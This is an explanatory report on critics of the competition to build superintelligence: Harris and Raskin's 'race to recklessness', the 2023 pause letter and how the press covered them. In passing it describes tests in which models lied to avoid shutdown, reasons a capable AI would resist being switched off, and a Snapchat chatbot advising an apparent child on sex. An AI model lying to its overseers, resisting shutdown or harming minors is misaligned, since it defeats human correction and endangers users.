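# The AI Race as the Danger: Warnings Against Competition to Build Superintelligence, Their Reach in the News and the Exits They Offer

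## The race story and the stories told against it

The "AI race" is the usual name for the competition among companies, and among countries, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Politicians and company heads mostly describe it as a contest their own side must win. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers and campaigners, joined lately by some company heads, have described the competition itself as the danger. They argue that haste leads developers to skip precautions and that the winner may be unable to control what it has built.

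The race story holds that within years, AI will do most of the mental work that people do now. Whoever gets there first can set vast numbers of these systems to work on science, industry and weapons, and will pull so far ahead that no rival catches up. On this view, someone is going to build them, and if the United States slows down to be careful and China does not, a one-party state will gain lasting power and could use the same systems to make its rule permanent. The responsible course is therefore to stay well ahead and use part of the lead to work on safety when the most dangerous moment comes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued this in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series Situational Awareness.

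*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), rejects the case for racing and identifies four assumptions behind it: that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough of a lead to dominate everyone else), that a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage, and that somebody else is already racing or soon will be. If any one of these assumptions is dropped, the case for racing loses most of its urgency.

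The race story is now commonplace in Washington. President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The idea is older than ChatGPT. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". That quote opens *Killer Apps* (2019), in which CNAS, a Washington defense think tank, gave an early warning against talk of an AI arms race.

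Both camps include people who think AI is dangerous. Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety risks, and thinks they would be greatest if the United States and China were closely matched. His remedy is a longer lead. Opponents of racing accept much of that diagnosis, but they doubt that a leading country would use its lead to be cautious, or that any lead would be enough.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary, however; Rendall and colleagues require most cognitive tasks, but a year earlier two of the same three authors required all of them. Some people think we may already have AGI. "We're not gonna get some big memo once we reach AGI," the former White House official R. David Edelman told Ryan Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a Brookings Institution podcast.

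That vagueness makes the race metaphor awkward. Critics writing in Lawfare object that a race implies a finish line and that AI competition has none. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify the finish line as a decisive strategic advantage, which would end the competition. They point out that nobody speaks of a race in gross domestic product, because no state of affairs would end it. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would necessarily gain a decisive strategic advantage.

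Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, "perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice", as Rendall and colleagues put it. AI might reach this level quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems writes the code and runs the experiments for a better one, so progress accelerates. AI could also speed up this process by helping to design better chips and produce more of them.

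Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, in the coding agents that now do much of the engineering at AI companies. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which take time. Both sides of the argument about racing cite this loop. Aschenbrenner argues that it could make a lead of only months decisive, while his opponents argue that it might leave engineers only months to notice and fix a fault. The subject long belonged to specialists, but by mid-September 2026 a string of incidents and researchers' warnings had pushed it to the center of public debate, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

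Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The fear of it rests on the unsolved problem of alignment, or getting AI to act as its makers intend. Trainers reward a system for what it does and know much less about why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training but different behavior in use. Whatever its goal, a very capable system would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even without malice, because it could not pursue that goal once off.

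The last two terms come from the study of news and argument. A frame is a news item's angle on what the problem is, who is to blame and what to do about it. In a clip that Hass plays, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", which frames falling behind as the problem and speed as the remedy. The headline of a story about the same competition on the news site Axios, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), frames the race as the problem and slowing down as the remedy.

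In this report, a counter-narrative is a story that opposes the race story by presenting the competition itself as the main danger. Much criticism of AI doesn't qualify. A complaint about biased hiring software, for example, doesn't challenge the race story, even when it is justified. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, sort the public argument over AI risk into three groups: people who warn of catastrophe from AGI, "accelerationists" who want the technology unleashed, and critical scholars of AI. The counter-narratives come mostly from the first group.

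### Two races under one name

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between around five companies (perhaps only two, he adds, and at most a dozen) and the other between the United States and China.

The company race is a contest to reach AGI first, and American firms dominate it. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Hass that it drives their spending on data centers and computing equipment, estimated at a trillion dollars or more for 2027. The researcher Jacob Coxon was referring to this race when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Noah Smith, 2026) reproduces his post.

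Observers disagree about whether the national race exists in the same sense. Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled," meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices, but being first to AGI is not their overriding goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh titled one paper *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, and elsewhere calls the superpower race largely a fiction. Edelman is less sure. He told Hass that both governments use the idea of a race, but he finds it "more baked into the dynamic in China" and more of an after-the-fact justification in the United States.

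Coverage that merges the race between companies with the race between countries hides a practical difference. A government can set rules for all the companies on its own soil, but no authority can do the same for sovereign states. Slowing a race between countries therefore takes an agreement and a way for each side to check that the other is keeping it.

The merger also helps people who want no rules at all. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls their argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that the state should give up rules that might slow its own developers, because outrunning the adversary matters more than anything else. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) recounts how opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the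 lead on AI". Ferguson hopes the same link can encourage restraint instead. He argues that the companies would have less cause to behave ruthlessly if the superpowers eased off.

### Three claims against racing

The people who tell counter-narratives disagree about whom to blame and what to ask for, but they draw on the same three claims in different proportions.

One argument against the race is that competition lowers safety standards. For example, three roofing firms in a town might all put up scaffolding before anyone climbs, which takes a day and costs several hundred dollars a job. If one firm stops doing this, it can quote less and win the work. The other two then have to lose customers or stop using scaffolding too. A year later, the three firms would divide the work much as before, but at lower prices and with every roofer unprotected, which none of the owners wanted. This is a race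 to the bottom, in which each party cuts standards because the others do. An inspector who fined all three firms could end it quickly, but a single owner who kept using scaffolding out of conscience would probably go out of business.

The worry is that AI companies racing each other will cut testing time and safety research and become less willing to hold a system back. Rendall and colleagues argue that developers can build AGI faster if they ignore safety, and that a race would leave less time for alignment work, draw money and people away from it and encourage secrecy. Companies have sometimes cited competition as their reason for loosening safeguards. After Anthropic dropped a unilateral safety commitment, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Futures Garden's *The AI Race*. His remark is good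 evidence of competitive pressure, but it does not settle whether the change made anyone less safe, since Anthropic's policy also holds that a company pausing alone could leave the world worse off.

Competition might in principle raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company set out to start a "race to the top", in which AI firms compete partly on safety. By September 2026 he no longer thought this was enough, and wanted the companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

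A bleaker claim is that the winner may not be able to control the AI it builds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make this claim without qualification. "It doesn't matter who 'wins' the race," they write in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, because good intentions do not transfer to a machine that nobody knows how to align. Few researchers are that certain. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in another post that Smith reproduces, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Rose Hadshar concluded in a 2023 review, which Rendall and colleagues cite, that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

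The claim matters even if it is far from certain, because it lowers the value of winning. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, concludes that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". How much the value falls depends on how bad one thinks losing would be, and the two camps disagree about that. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who see defeat as the worst outcome might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some Cold Warriors would rather have been dead than Red.

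This claim is also separate from the one about standards, because a single careful developer with no rivals could still build something it cannot control. Common rules for competitors would solve the roofers' problem but might do nothing about this one, so people who worry most about loss of control tend to ask for a ban.

Another claim is that believing in a race helps create one. If American leaders think China is racing, they speed up, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to race that they may not have had before. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the risks of race talk separately from the risks of an actual race. In 2019, Heather Roff argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describing the competition in military terms could lead governments to adopt policies that escalate rivalry and make conflict more likely.

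Direct evidence for this is thin. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, whose first line declares a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's testimony, and nobody has measured how far Beijing responds to American words as opposed to American chips and money. The claim is also in tension with the other two, because warning the public about a deadly race also tells them that a race is under way, and a government may believe that but ignore the danger.

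### Eight cases, 2023 to 2026

- 2023: Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, critics of social media's "race to the bottom" for attention, warn of a "race to recklessness" in AI.
- March 2023: An open letter from the Future of Life Institute asks AI labs for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
- From 2023: The physicist Max Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" that nobody wins.
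- From 2023: Popular explainers turn to the prisoner's dilemma and to Moloch, Scott Alexander's 2014 image of ruinous competition.
- November 2024: A commission of the US Congress proposes a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI, and critics reply that such a race defeats itself.
- 2025: Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the US–China race to superintelligence is a dangerous fiction.
- 2025: Campaigners for a treaty or a ban gather support, notably with October's Statement on Superintelligence.
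- September 2026: Amodei calls for a slowdown, and the heads of rival AI companies back him.

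## From social media's "race to the bottom" to AI's "race to recklessness"

The phrase "race to recklessness" came from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had already spent years campaigning against another technology race. Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Raskin, a technologist, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that became known for criticizing social media. Both contributed to *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary. Estimates of its audience come from people promoting their work. Steve Wozniak gave a figure of 100 million when he introduced the pair in 2023, and the Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Tristan Harris*, now gives more than 150 million.

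### The race for attention

Social media platforms charge users nothing and sell advertisers access to them. The longer people stay, the more advertisements a platform can show. But a day has a fixed number of hours, so platforms compete for users' limited time. Harris made this argument at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* hearing in June 2019.

Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee that apps with filters that make faces prettier hold attention better than apps without them. If one photo app adds such a filter, the head of a rival app may think the filters are bad for teenagers and leave them out, but the rival then loses users, and later advertisers. So the rival adds filters too. Neither app now has an edge, teenagers on both have the filters, and the apps keep competing from that new baseline.

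Harris described several rounds of this. Designers borrowed from slot machines, so pulling down on the screen sometimes brings something new and sometimes nothing. Infinite scroll removed the bottom of the page, where people used to stop. Follower counts and "likes" got users hooked on attention from one another. Then the platforms competed to build software that could best predict which video a person would watch next, and by 2019, Harris said, recommendations drove 70 percent of YouTube's traffic. He called the contest a "race to the bottom of the brain stem" because each round appeals to a more primitive impulse than the last.

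This is the same race to the bottom as the roofers', except that the companies compete for attention instead of on price. Harris also argued that addiction, polarization and false news were parts of one system, so treating them separately would fail. He asked the senators to change the business model and to give platforms a duty to act in their users' interest, like the duty doctors and lawyers have to their clients.

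Harris's account of the incentive is convincing, and anyone with a phone can check much of it, but his account of the damage is less convincing. He cited a 170 percent rise in "high depressive symptoms" among teenage girls between 2010 and 2017, which coincided with the spread of social media but does not show that social media caused it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has followed Harris from campaign to campaign, accuses him in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* of presenting causal claims as facts and stoking a moral panic.

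### "The AI Dilemma"

At a conference in 2015, Harris was frustrated that people were worrying about runaway machines when, as he saw it, social media was already a runaway AI. He changed his mind in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when acquaintances at AI companies phoned to say that the arms race between the companies was out of control and to ask him to help warn the public. He told this story on the podcast Making Sense (transcript from The Singju Post, 2026). He and Raskin interviewed what he calls the top 100 people in AI and turned the results into a talk, "The AI Dilemma", which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. A recording of the March 9 talk in San Francisco, posted as the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), had about 3.4 million views on YouTube by April 2024.

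Harris and Raskin organized the talk around three rules. First, a new technology creates new responsibilities, just as lawyers had to work out a right to privacy once cameras were mass-produced. Second, if the technology confers power, it starts a race. Third, if the competitors do not coordinate, "the race will end in tragedy", because no single competitor can stop it.

They described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, because fairly simple AI systems pick what appears in each user's feed, and said humanity had lost. The second contact is with systems that produce text, images and voices. The race to the bottom of the brain stem becomes a "race to intimacy", and the company whose chatbot becomes a person's closest confidant will win it.

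Much of Harris and Raskin's evidence concerned speed. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years, and ChatGPT two months. Microsoft had just put its chatbot within one click on Windows computers. Snapchat, whose audience is very young, had pinned one to the top of users' friends lists. Posing as a 13-year-old, Raskin told it about a planned trip with someone 18 years older, and it offered tips on candles and music for their first time having sex. That exchange is the strongest evidence in the talk because it shows that a company released a product to children before catching an obvious danger. Harris attributes the release to Snapchat's fear of losing to rivals, which is plausible but his own interpretation.

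Harris's rule that a technology race ends in tragedy without coordination is hard to test. Commercial aviation conferred power and set off fierce competition, yet it became very safe. Regulators had a large part in that, so Harris could count it as a case of coordination. If every good outcome counts as coordination, no case can refute the rule, and it is better treated as advice.

Harris told the audience that the talk's subject was "not the AGI apocalypse", in which a machine improves itself until nobody can restrain it, although Raskin called that a real concern. Their main request was therefore modest. They wanted companies to slow the public release of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, while research continued. The open letter that appeared later that month went further and asked for a pause in training. Slower release would have given engineers time to fix the Snapchat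 chatbot, but it would do much less about a system that becomes dangerous while still inside the company.

### On the evening news

In late March, Lester Holt of NBC interviewed Harris and Raskin for a series called "A.I. Revolution". Harris compared the launch of ChatGPT to a starting gun and said every other company then felt it had to deploy too or lose to Microsoft. "The race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness," he said, arguing that nobody can move that fast and also get it right.

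In a few minutes, viewers heard about a problem, its cause and a remedy. The problem was the pace of deployment, and the blame fell on competition more than on any one company. When Holt asked whether a chief executive could realistically take a pause, Harris agreed that one company could not. The remedy was for the companies to negotiate together, as governments had when they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Holt also passed on replies from Microsoft, which spoke of guardrails, and Google, which spoke of "rigorous testing and ethics reviews". Nobody in the segment mentioned China, so the audience heard only about a race between companies.

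### The number about extinction

The talk and the broadcast used the same statistic. In the talk, Harris said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". He asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

The number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them replied, or 17 percent. The survey approached the subject in several ways:

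- How likely is it that the long-run effect of human-level AI will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? The median answer was 5 percent. Some 48 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and a quarter gave zero.
- How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? This question went to a random subset, whose median was 5 percent.
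- How likely is it that human inability to control AI will cause the same outcome? A different random subset had a median of 10 percent.

Harris and Raskin took the question with the highest median and dropped the words about disempowerment. Oddly, that median was also higher than the one for the broader question about AI causing extinction. Failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts points this out and suggests that the gap may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or to the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

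Weiss-Blatt calls the claim false. She reports in Techdirt that only 162 people answered the question about control and that 81 of them gave 10 percent or more, and she objects to presenting 81 people as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has answered this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She explains that fewer people answered the questions about extinction because the survey showed each question to a random share of respondents to fit more questions in, not because people skipped them. The smaller group is therefore still a fair sample of everyone who took part. Her reply mostly concerns a larger survey from 2023, with 2,778 respondents. In that survey, people who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as the whole group, which is good evidence that the result does not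 depend on people who were already very worried.

The small number of answers matters less than Weiss-Blatt suggests. With 162 randomly chosen answers, the sampling error is about eight percentage points either way, so "roughly half of those who replied" is fair. The people who never replied are a bigger problem, and Grace can only argue that the resulting bias is probably small. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect funders linked to effective altruism, a movement strongly interested in extinction risk, influenced the wording of the questions. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder.

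The comparison to a plane is the weakest part, because aircraft engineers have test results and crash records, while the survey's respondents were guessing about machines that nobody had built. The question also set no time limit. Holt presented the figure better on NBC, telling viewers that nearly half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, which matches the 48 percent. Raskin still made the plane comparison afterward.

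### From the Senate to the cinema

In September 2023 Harris and Raskin attended the Senate's AI Insight Forum with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other company heads. Senator Chuck Schumer asked whether government needed to regulate AI, and everyone raised a hand, according to Harris's account in Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*. Harris found this hopeful but said the group had not discussed in any detail how to regulate. The show of hands did not commit the companies to anything. More than two years later, when Fortune published Angelo's (2026) article on Harris, *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*, AI companies were still operating under minimal regulation, and President Trump had signed an order meant to override state laws.

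By then Harris had changed his argument. The edited text of his April 2025 TED talk, *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), puts loss of control near the center. He told the audience that he used to be very skeptical of stories about AI systems that scheme or try to escape, then cited recent tests in which models lied to avoid being shut down. He now described the prize in the race as AGI rather than a place in people's private lives, and argued that lawsuits and lost jobs didn't matter to the companies compared with that prize.

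He also described two ways to fail. If everyone gets powerful AI, fraud, hacking and home-made pathogens cause chaos. If only a few companies or governments get it, the result is a dystopia, because nobody can be trusted with so much power. The "narrow path" of the title runs between them and matches power with responsibility at every level. The TED page for the talk, *Why AI is our ultimate test and greatest invitation* (Harris, 2025), showed about 383,000 plays by mid-May 2025, a good start but far short of the millions who had watched "The AI Dilemma".

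Harris could speak for hours on podcasts instead of minutes, and business reporters covered what he said. The Fortune article was about his appearance on The Diary of a CEO the previous November. Angelo quotes his point that competition pushes every company to "take the most shortcuts", but the headline and most of the article are about jobs, so Fortune's readers mainly got a warning about one effect of the race.

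The most ambitious attempt to reach the public was a film, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which Focus Features released in 2026. In it, Daniel Roher, who directed the film with Charlie Tyrell, is about to become a father and asks people in AI whether this is a good time to have a child. Apple TV's cast list includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Harris says the film presents interviews with the worried, then the optimists, before turning to the arms race, which he calls "the only story that matters".

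Harris and Raskin want *The AI Doc* to have the effect of *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that reached about 100 million Americans in 1983. President Reagan wrote that it depressed him, and Harris credits it with helping to prepare the ground for Reagan's 1986 meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Harris offers weak evidence for that influence, a note that the film's director is supposed to have received from the White House. *The AI Doc* has had a far smaller audience. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026) gives its American box office as $1,271,825, about half of it from the opening weekend. At around $12 a ticket, that is roughly 100,000 people, or one for every thousand who watched *The Day After*, not counting anyone who saw *The AI Doc* at home or at a free screening.

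Raskin also hopes that the right few people will see the documentary. In *The race no one can win*, an episode of the business podcast Masters of Scale, he said that the president of Iceland had offered to help after someone sent the film to the most influential people they knew.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The comparison with social media is strongest on speed of release and competition for users. Harris described how this competition works on public television, in GZERO World's *The Dangers of Unchecked AI* (December 2025). An impressive model attracts users. The company shows its user numbers to investors, spends the investors' money on chips and engineers, and trains the next model on what users typed, which attracts more users. A chatbot that flatters people and keeps them talking therefore helps its maker, much as infinite scroll helped social networks.

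The two industries make money differently, however. A social network earns more from each extra hour of use because it can show more advertisements, while a company that sells a chatbot for a flat monthly fee earns nothing more from a subscriber who talks to it all night and has to pay for the computing. Harris told GZERO World that AI companies want long conversations for the sake of investors and training data, "not because of advertising", and that their real incentive is to reach AGI first. This undercuts the remedy he offered in 2019, which was to change how platforms earned money. That might have ended the race for attention, but a company that wants AGI will keep racing under almost any pricing model.

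Social media also never became a contest between states in the same way. No government believed that falling behind in social media would lose it a war, but many officials do fear losing to China in AI. In response to this fear, Harris and Raskin argued in 2023 that reckless release weakens the country that does it, that Chinese developers mostly copy what Americans publish, and that Beijing was holding language models back from its own public because it could not control what they said. The last argument held up poorly, and by the time of the TED talk Harris himself was discussing the achievements of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

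Harris has kept the first answer, which dates back to his Senate testimony. He argued there that the nation that did the least harm to its people's attention and mental health would come out ahead. In 2026 he was still using social media as the example. He said on Making Sense that America won that race and then turned the "psychological bazooka" it had won on itself. His counter-narrative is gentler than most because he accepts that the United States is competing with China and says he wants to make sure it does not lose. But in his view, the competition is over who governs the technology best.

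The largest difference is loss of control. Social media's harms built up in public over years, and governments could still act late. Raskin says a quarter of the world's population lives in countries that have banned social media for children or say they will, and he thinks Australia made it possible for the others to follow by going first. People would not get that second chance with an AI system they could no longer correct. The analogy may therefore make the danger of AI seem more familiar, and easier to recover from, than Harris now believes it is.

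He also claims too much for it as a way of predicting the future. Harris likes to quote the investor Charlie Munger, who said that if you showed him the incentives, he would show you the outcome. This kind of reasoning helped Harris and his colleague Raskin predict the direction of change but was little help with its timing. In 2023 they announced that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that whoever had more computing power would win, but human campaigns fought that election in a fairly ordinary way. Their less exact forecasts did better. Chatbot companions spread, and by 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, so good at finding security flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organizations.

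### The ways out, and the belief that there are none

Harris has offered various proposals rather than a single plan. In 2023 he and Raskin admitted that they did not know the answer and passed on ideas from others. Under those proposals, companies would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. They would also have to know who their customers are and pay for the damage if a model leaks and someone misuses it. By 2025 his list had grown to include limits on AI companions for children, protection for employees who report dangers, and product liability for AI.

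Liability fits the argument about the race well because it makes cutting corners expensive for every company at once. In DLD's *Why Tristan Harris Fears a “Race to Recklessness” in AI*, Harris compares it to construction, where developers take more care because they are liable if something goes wrong. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and only if someone is still there to sue and the company can still pay. Liability therefore suits cases like a chatbot that endangers a child, but it suits a catastrophe very poorly. An American court can also do little about a laboratory in China.

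Harris looks to agreements between countries to address the larger danger. He told GZERO World that the United States and China might accept limits once both understood that AI is hard to control, and he pointed to their leaders' agreement to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. His other precedents are the nuclear test ban, the restraint most countries have shown over editing human embryos, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He concedes that AI is a much harder problem than any of these.

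The test ban is a more awkward precedent than he acknowledges. In "The AI Dilemma" he compared the public release of AI systems to testing bombs above ground. The 1963 treaty ended most above-ground tests, but the superpowers moved their testing underground and kept building weapons. A deal that only slowed public release could likewise leave companies training ever stronger systems and keeping them in-house.

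Harris thinks the first obstacle is the belief that nothing can be done. In *The Narrow Path* he argues that the present course is a choice, since the laws of physics would not push AI into society if nobody on Earth wanted it. Calling it "inevitable" is self-fulfilling, because people who believe it stop looking for alternatives, whereas calling it "difficult" leaves room to try. Raskin compares saying "inevitable" to "casting a spell" and asks how hard anyone has tried. He says nobody has locked delegates from 100 countries in a hotel for six weeks until they came out with an agreement.

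On Making Sense, Harris added that the belief is convenient because developers who think someone will build the machine regardless can build it without feeling responsible. He calls this an "ethical off-ramp". He also suggested that some company heads have half accepted the end of humanity so long as their own creation replaces it. That is guesswork about what they think, but his point about responsibility doesn't depend on it, since anyone can excuse themselves by saying "if I don't build it, someone else will".

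His solution is what game theorists call common knowledge, in which everyone sees the danger and knows that everyone else sees it. Ignorance is part of the problem. Raskin says that when he described some alarming AI incidents to an audience of 100 or 200 people at the United Nations, only two or three had heard of them. But companies that understand the danger may still race if each expects the others to, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Raskin sets a more demanding condition. He told Masters of Scale that the race will end when the fear of everyone losing becomes greater than "the fear of me losing to you".

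## The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

At the end of March 2023, Harris and Raskin signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Staff of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, wrote it with advice from AI researchers. The institute's president is Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who calls the contest a "suicide race". The letter was the first of the counter-narratives to make news around the world.

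The opening paragraph of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) describes an "out-of-control race" among AI labs to build and release increasingly powerful "digital minds" that no one, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control. The letter does not mention China or any contest between countries. It also does not use the word "extinction", but one of its questions is whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Others are about propaganda and job losses.

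### What the institute asked for

The request itself was short:

- The pause would cover the training of AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model that OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. People could go on using existing systems, and other AI research could continue.
- It would begin immediately and last at least six months.
- It would be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors".
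- If the companies did not agree to it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check them. Any system that followed the rules should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It quoted OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast their computing power grew. The institute agreed and said that point was "now".

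Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the letter became news, gave a partial answer. The total computation used to train a model is a good proxy for its power, so a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold. That is workable for six months. Over several years, however, a fixed threshold would allow systems well beyond GPT-4, because engineers keep finding ways to get a better model out of the same computation.

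The other difficulty was that the letter asked for a six-month pause but set a safety standard that implied a much longer one. No developer in 2023 could have shown that a giant model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, because nobody could reliably predict what such models would do. The institute conceded in its FAQs that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

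### Who signed, and what they expected

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when news of it broke on March 29, and 27,565 had signed by May 5. They included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. The institute's list of prominent signatories also includes three researchers at the AI company DeepMind and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, but not the chief executives of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

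The letter spread on social media before the institute was ready, and some people added other people's names without their knowledge. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions false signatures for Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute then began checking signatures.

Many of the real signatories did not expect a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". But the respondents did share a belief that AI companies were moving too fast.

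Several signatories blamed competition for this. Phillip Isola, an MIT researcher who had spent a year at OpenAI, said "this is all happening because of competition". Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought the companies did not want to destroy the world but did not trust one another to stop. Some signatories therefore meant the letter to help developers. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, said it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, presumably because a manager who wants to delay a model can point to a thousand experts. Others wanted to alert regulators or the public.

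Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted replied, so the exact proportions mean little. But signatories who took the time to discuss the letter probably liked it more than most, which makes their low hopes more telling. Musk also doubted the pause would happen, saying in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to it (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). The next month he announced xAI, his own company for building advanced AI.

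### What the headlines led with

Musk's name was a large part of why the letter made the news. AllSides, a website that compares how outlets on the left and right report a story, found in *Tech Experts, Including Elon Musk, Call for Pause on AI Development* that coverage was much the same across the political spectrum, "with almost every headline featuring Musk's name".

Nine early headlines give a rough idea of the rest of the coverage. Three are the examples AllSides chose, two are from Fortune, and the others are from CNN, the Associated Press, the Boston broadcaster GBH and the website of ITIF, a technology think tank. All nine mention a pause, halt, ban or moratorium. Seven include Musk's name, five include the word "race", and none mentions extinction. The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that the letter's warning about a race got more coverage than one might expect in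 a story about celebrities.

The articles also told readers what the signatories wanted. CNN's *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, 2023) opened with the six-month stop and turned to Musk in the next paragraph. The Associated Press story *Musk, scientists call for halt to AI race sparked by ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023) led with the question of whether companies were moving too fast. GBH (2023) quoted the sentence about the race, the terms of the pause and the call for governments to step in, though it described the gravest risks as "out of the realms of science fiction". One headline on AllSides wrongly described the request as a "Pause on ChatGPT", which would have stayed online under the proposal.

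One article, Bove's (2023) *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, focused on competition. It discussed the letter alongside reports that companies competing for the lead in AI were shrinking the teams meant to keep them careful. These cuts are what we would expect to see in a race to the bottom, but they don't prove there was one, since technology companies were laying off staff of all kinds that winter.

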